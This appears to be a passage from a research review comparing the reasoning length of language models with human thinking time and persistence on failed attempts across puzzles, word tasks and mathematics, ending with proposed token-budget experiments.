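| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning training | 0.20 |

All eight are reliably above zero, so question length can't fully explain the agreement. People's times are noisy, which limits how well anything can predict them, and gpt-oss-120b accounts for about 35% of the predictable variation. The gap between R1 and V3 was again small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.22).

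The study argues that the models couldn't have used a shortcut to judge difficulty here and must have searched for an explanation. The absence of formal markers makes this more plausible, but a model could still have learned which everyday situations usually call for more discussion. The items also come from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training.

In this collection, people and models tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on items that R1 solved and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, slightly worse than guessing. The longer reasoning could therefore reflect how hard an item is for people or how hard it is for the model.

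Content moderation is another case where the right answer is partly a matter of opinion. In 2025, the sociologist Thomas Davidson had people and three reasoning models judge pairs of posts whose features varied at random. The models' reasoning effort predicted people's decision times. Both people and models worked longer when the two posts matched on an important feature, which left less to tell them apart. Because the features varied at random, we can infer that the match caused the extra work, but not that people or the models estimated how hard the choice would be.

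The agreement between reasoning length and human thinking time largely disappears with invented words. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used two Italian experiments in which 60 people each judged similarity of meaning. In one, they chose which of two invented words, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, was closer to a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism). In the other, they matched an invented word to one of two real ones. The invented words have no dictionary meanings, but people pick up hints from fragments that resemble real words.

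Chen and colleagues compared the time people took with the reasoning lengths of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, using two prompts for each experiment. Only one of the eight correlations was significant (0.28, for o4-mini), and with eight tests there is about a one in three chance that at least one will be significant by chance. R1's four correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.21 and averaged almost zero. The paper also measured difficulty by how evenly people's answers were split. This measure was related to o4-mini's reasoning length in one of the experiments and to R1's in neither.

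With only 50 items, each experiment would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.3 nearly half the time. The results are therefore compatible with a weak relationship, especially for o4-mini, but not with one as strong as that found in arithmetic.

The likely reason is that the models weren't solving the same problem as people. When both options were invented words, R1 and o4-mini agreed with people's choices no more often than chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that splitting text into tokens hides the fragments that people respond to. GPT-4o's tokens break *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, which preserves a real Italian ending, but they break *silargloipe* into four pieces that mean nothing to an Italian reader. If people find an item hard because its fragments suggest different answers, there is no reason to expect longer reasoning from a model that can't detect those fragments. Reasoning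 length follows human difficulty only where the same features make a problem hard for both people and models.

### What a shared ordering can show

If reasoning length correlates with human thinking time within a task, the model isn't simply giving every problem the same length, or one length to each broad category. Whatever sets the length must respond to fairly fine differences between problems, such as whether a sum needs carrying. Researchers can also use token counts to predict which problems people will find slow.

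The correlation between reasoning length and human thinking time is weak evidence of effort regulation. When Hu and colleagues tested R1 on 32 syllogisms, it solved all of them but tended to write more on those that took people longer. Its chance of success was apparently close to certain on every syllogism, so differences in that chance can't explain the differences in length. The pattern could arise because harder syllogisms need longer solutions, because R1 learned to associate certain kinds of problems with longer reasoning, or because R1 regulates its effort and takes longer to become sure of its answer on the hard ones.

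Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) used a more direct test with people in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. They analysed more than 12 million online games, relating players' thinking time to how much further computation would help in each position, not just to how hard the position was. Players thought longer when doing so would help more, and this relationship was stronger in better players.

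An experimenter could do the same with a reasoning model. They would first cut off its reasoning at several lengths on each problem, many times over, and measure how much each extra stretch raises its accuracy. They could then pick problems that take people equally long but differ in how much the model gains from more reasoning. If the model reasoned longer where it gained more, its reasoning length would track how much the reasoning helps it and not just how long people take, though a mapping learned from reward could also produce that result. The ordering of problems also doesn't show how effort is divided among attempts at a single problem, which Wang finds people and reasoning models do in opposite ways.

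## Failed attempts: whether people and models persist or give up

Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem to separate how people and models allocate effort from how they register difficulty. The comparison used the same data as the correlation between reasoning length and human thinking time.

An invented example shows how the two can differ. Solvers A and B each attempt an easy puzzle ten times and a hard one ten times, with no memory of earlier attempts. Both solve the easy puzzle nine times and the hard one twice.

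| Average minutes | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzle, all attempts | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Easy puzzle, successes | 8 | 7 |
| Easy puzzle, failure | 4 | 13 |
| Hard puzzle, all attempts | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Hard puzzle, successes | 24 | 8 |
| Hard puzzle, failures | 12 | 16 |

A and B have identical overall averages, so a correlation across puzzles can't distinguish them. But A's failures last half as long as its successes, while B's failures last about twice as long as its successes.

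Combining the puzzles would also hide A's pattern. Overall, its successes average 10.9 minutes and its failures 11.1, because most of the successes come from the easy puzzle, where every attempt is quick. Comparing attempts at the same puzzle removes this effect.

### Visual puzzles

Wang's main data are 4,091 human attempts at 400 ARC grid puzzles, about ten per puzzle, and single attempts by six reasoning models. The models' reasoning was somewhat longer on puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. Wang then measured the gap between failures and successes across all puzzles:

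$$d = \frac{\bar{\ell}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{right}}}{s}$$

The barred terms are average logarithms of duration, in seconds for people and tokens for models, and *s* is the typical spread of those logarithms. A positive *d* means that failures ran longer. The four models with enough usable answers had very large values of *d*, between 1.47 and 3.13, while the value for people was −0.10.

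People resembled solver A. Their successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle (a slope of 0.24 log units). The models resembled solver B, with failed attempts lasting about 31% longer than successful ones (a slope of −0.27). When Wang fitted both groups together, the models' slope was 0.66 log units lower than people's (95% interval 0.50 to 0.81).

However, people's times include filling in the answer grid, whereas the model's token count excludes its answer. Accounting for the number of edits to the grid cut the human slope from 0.24 to 0.125. Wang takes the edits as a sign of engagement, but completing an answer may also take more edits than abandoning one.

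### Intuitive and relational reasoning

The pattern was similar on 144 questions about everyday physical and social situations, though less certain for people. On the same question, the models' failed attempts were about 39% longer than their successful ones. People's successful attempts were about 11% longer than their failed ones, but this could be chance (p = 0.087). The difference between the models' and people's slopes was −0.41 and reliable.

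On relational problems, such as working out who is tallest, the result for models depends on the analysis. When Wang fitted people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both, with slopes of 0.42 for people and 0.31 for models. When Wang fitted them together, the slope was 0.47 for people but −0.50 for models, meaning that the models' failed attempts were longer.

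The likely reason is how each analysis estimates the usual length of a problem. The separate fit uses the models' own attempts. The joint fit uses one shared value per problem, which mostly reflects people because there are 13,540 human attempts and only 348 model attempts. If a problem is quick for people but hard for models, the joint fit doesn't fully correct for its difficulty to the models, so their long failures on it look like persistence. Each model also made only five to eight errors, so both estimates are uncertain. The joint fit has the same weakness on the visual puzzles, but it matters less there because the slopes from the separate fits still differ by 0.51.

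### Many attempts by one model

Each model tried each problem only once, so even the separate fits compare different models. If R1 solves a puzzle with little reasoning and another model fails after reasoning at length, the puzzle may be harder for the other model, and its long reasoning would again be difficulty registration. Ruling this out requires many attempts by one model at the same problem.

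For *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four models answer each of 90 competition mathematics problems 20 times. The table shows how accurate each model would be if we always took its shortest answer, a random one or its longest.

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
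| R1 version with 32 billion weights | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| Updated DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Each comparison uses the same model and problem, so neither can explain the gap. Hassid and colleagues left out attempts that hit the 32,768-token limit, many of which were stuck in loops. Including them would make the failures even longer on average.

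On 198 science questions, each model's shortest answers were also more accurate than its longest, by 8 to 13 percentage points. The exception was the hardest third of the questions for each model, where the updated R1's right and wrong answers both averaged 17,900 tokens and the other three models' right answers were slightly longer than their wrong ones. On the hardest third of the mathematics problems, R1's right answers were shorter, averaging 23,000 tokens compared with 31,700 for its wrong ones.

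*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* compared 16 attempts at each question from each of ten models, subtracting each question's average. For most models, longer attempts were less often right in both mathematics and science, though results were mixed on easier mathematics problems. Very short attempts can also do badly. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked attempts at each question by length and found that accuracy was highest at intermediate lengths. Wang's result for models therefore generally holds within single models, most clearly in hard mathematics, though with exceptions.

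### Expected gain

Wang explains the difference in terms of the value of computation. People may stop when further progress looks unlikely, while models may keep treating another step as promising. The two could also expect the same progress but value it differently, because a person weighs it against time and effort, while a model's training may have rewarded features of long answers for their own sake.

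The text of the failed attempts loosely fits this interpretation. At equal length, the models' failures on the visual puzzles contained 0.43 more hesitation words, such as "wait" and "hmm", per thousand characters than their successes. Failures on the relational problems repeated more of their own wording. Neither difference was reliable in the other task. On AIME 2024 problems, *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports about 1.2 clusters of backtracking in correct attempts and 3.9 in wrong ones, by one of its measures. In the wrong attempts, new clusters were still appearing near the end.

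But a model can spend longer on failed attempts than on successful ones without expecting to make progress. Suppose it has a 30% chance of finding the answer in each 1,000 tokens, and stops when it finds the answer or reaches 8,000 tokens. Its successes will average about 2,800 tokens, and its failures will all take 8,000, even though it never estimates how the attempt is going. Continuing isn't necessarily wasteful either, because the chance of finding the answer in the next 1,000 tokens is the same late in the attempt as at the start.

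Reasoning models aren't the only ones that write more when they fail. DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning stage, also wrote more when it was wrong on the relational problems (*d* = 1.41). The difference was in the same direction on the visual puzzles, but it got only 18 of those right, and the interval includes zero. In models trained with GRPO, the length bias could add to the effect.

There is better evidence that models persist where they should start again. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* took wrong attempts by R1, cut them off after the last line of reasoning that R1 had abandoned, and let R1 continue eight times from there. R1 reached the right answer 9.7% of the time with the abandoned line left in and 23.8% of the time with it deleted. For gpt-oss-120b, deletion raised the figure from 16.5% to 27.3%. All these attempts had originally failed, so the average abandoned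 line probably does less harm. Still, a model that monitored its work well would do more to escape a failed line's influence than write "wait" and continue.

Models sometimes give up. Their reasoning can get shorter on the hardest puzzles, and *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a model that stopped counting the items in a list at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count". The answer was still correct.

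### Whether people disengage

Experiments on giving up support the part of Wang's explanation about people. In *Giving up problem solving*, Payne and Duggan (2011) gave people unsolvable puzzles about measuring water with jars and told them accurately how likely a puzzle was to have a solution. People worked longer when a solution was more likely and when there were more possible states to explore, as they should if they were weighing the value of further computation.

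Wang's data can't show that anyone gave up, because they don't identify people across puzzles. Persistent people may simply succeed more often. In *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* (Ackerman, Binah-Pollak and Lauterman, 2023), Chinese students spent more time on shape puzzles than Israeli students or Western adults did, and solved more of them. Pooling such groups would tend to make successful attempts look longer than failed ones, even if nobody gave up.

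The result can reverse when researchers account for differences between the people answering. Goldhammer, Naumann and Greiff (2015), in *More is not Always Better*, gave 230 students 36 pattern puzzles with eight answer options and no time limit. After adjusting for each student's ability and each puzzle's difficulty, they found that wrong answers generally took longer. Doubling the time was associated with about 36% lower odds of being right. This association was strongest for able students on easy puzzles, and it disappeared or slightly reversed for weak students on hard ones. Wang's human slope was also higher on the hardest quarter of the visual puzzles (0.32) than on the easiest (0.13).

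Goldhammer and colleagues suggest that students keep searching when their rule fits none of the options, but stop when a partly correct answer looks finished. A student who fails quickly may therefore have been wrongly confident rather than giving up. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports this kind of failure on an ARC-type puzzle, where most people quickly reached either the right answer or one of two common wrong ones. But people don't always fail quickly. *Errors, Fast and Slow* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2024) reports that, across 31 experiments in several fields, errors were faster than correct answers in some cases and slower in others.

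People also persist in vain. Among failed attempts at Wang's visual puzzles, the slowest quarter had a median of 79 grid edits, compared with 16 in the fastest quarter. When Ackerman reanalysed her earlier word-puzzle data, people took an average of 44.2 seconds to answer "don't know" and 25.6 seconds to submit a solution. The puzzles they declined were probably harder, but they didn't abandon them at once. In a later experiment, 63 people started with a full bonus and lost four pence for every wrong answer but nothing for declining. Only one person declined every question immediately, which guaranteed the whole bonus.

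Time pressure only partly helps people give up on unsolvable tasks. In *Conditions under which college students cease learning*, 54% of students with a time limit quit an unsolvable task and 46% continued to the maximum number of trials. People adjust how long they persist to their chances of success, but often too little, so the phrase "Humans disengage" in Wang's title is too strong.

### Assigning token budgets at random

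The length of a failed attempt doesn't show whether the extra reasoning was worth trying. Wang proposes an experiment that sets the available length instead of observing it. The experimenter would run the same model on the same problem many times, assign each run a token budget at random, and ask for an answer when the reasoning ends or the budget runs out. The quantity to estimate is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \mathrm{do}(B = b),\ \text{model},\ \text{problem})$$

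where *B* is the budget and "do" means that the experimenter sets it to *b*. Random assignment matters because the budget then can't depend on how well an attempt is going.

Suppose a model's accuracy is 40% with a limit of 4,000 tokens, 60% with 8,000 and 61% with 16,000. Raising the limit to 8,000 is worthwhile even though 40% of attempts still fail, so a sensible policy would include failures of that length. Raising it to 16,000 adds only one percentage point, so a model whose failures routinely run that long would gain almost nothing from most of the extra reasoning.

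The experiment would measure how much more reasoning helps on average, but not whether the model can tell a promising attempt from a hopeless one. To test that, the experimenter could pause many attempts at the same problem after 8,000 tokens, then continue each one several times from that point with enough tokens to finish. The share of continuations that succeed would estimate that attempt's chance of success. If the model regulates its effort according to this chance, it should stop sooner or change its approach when the chance is low.
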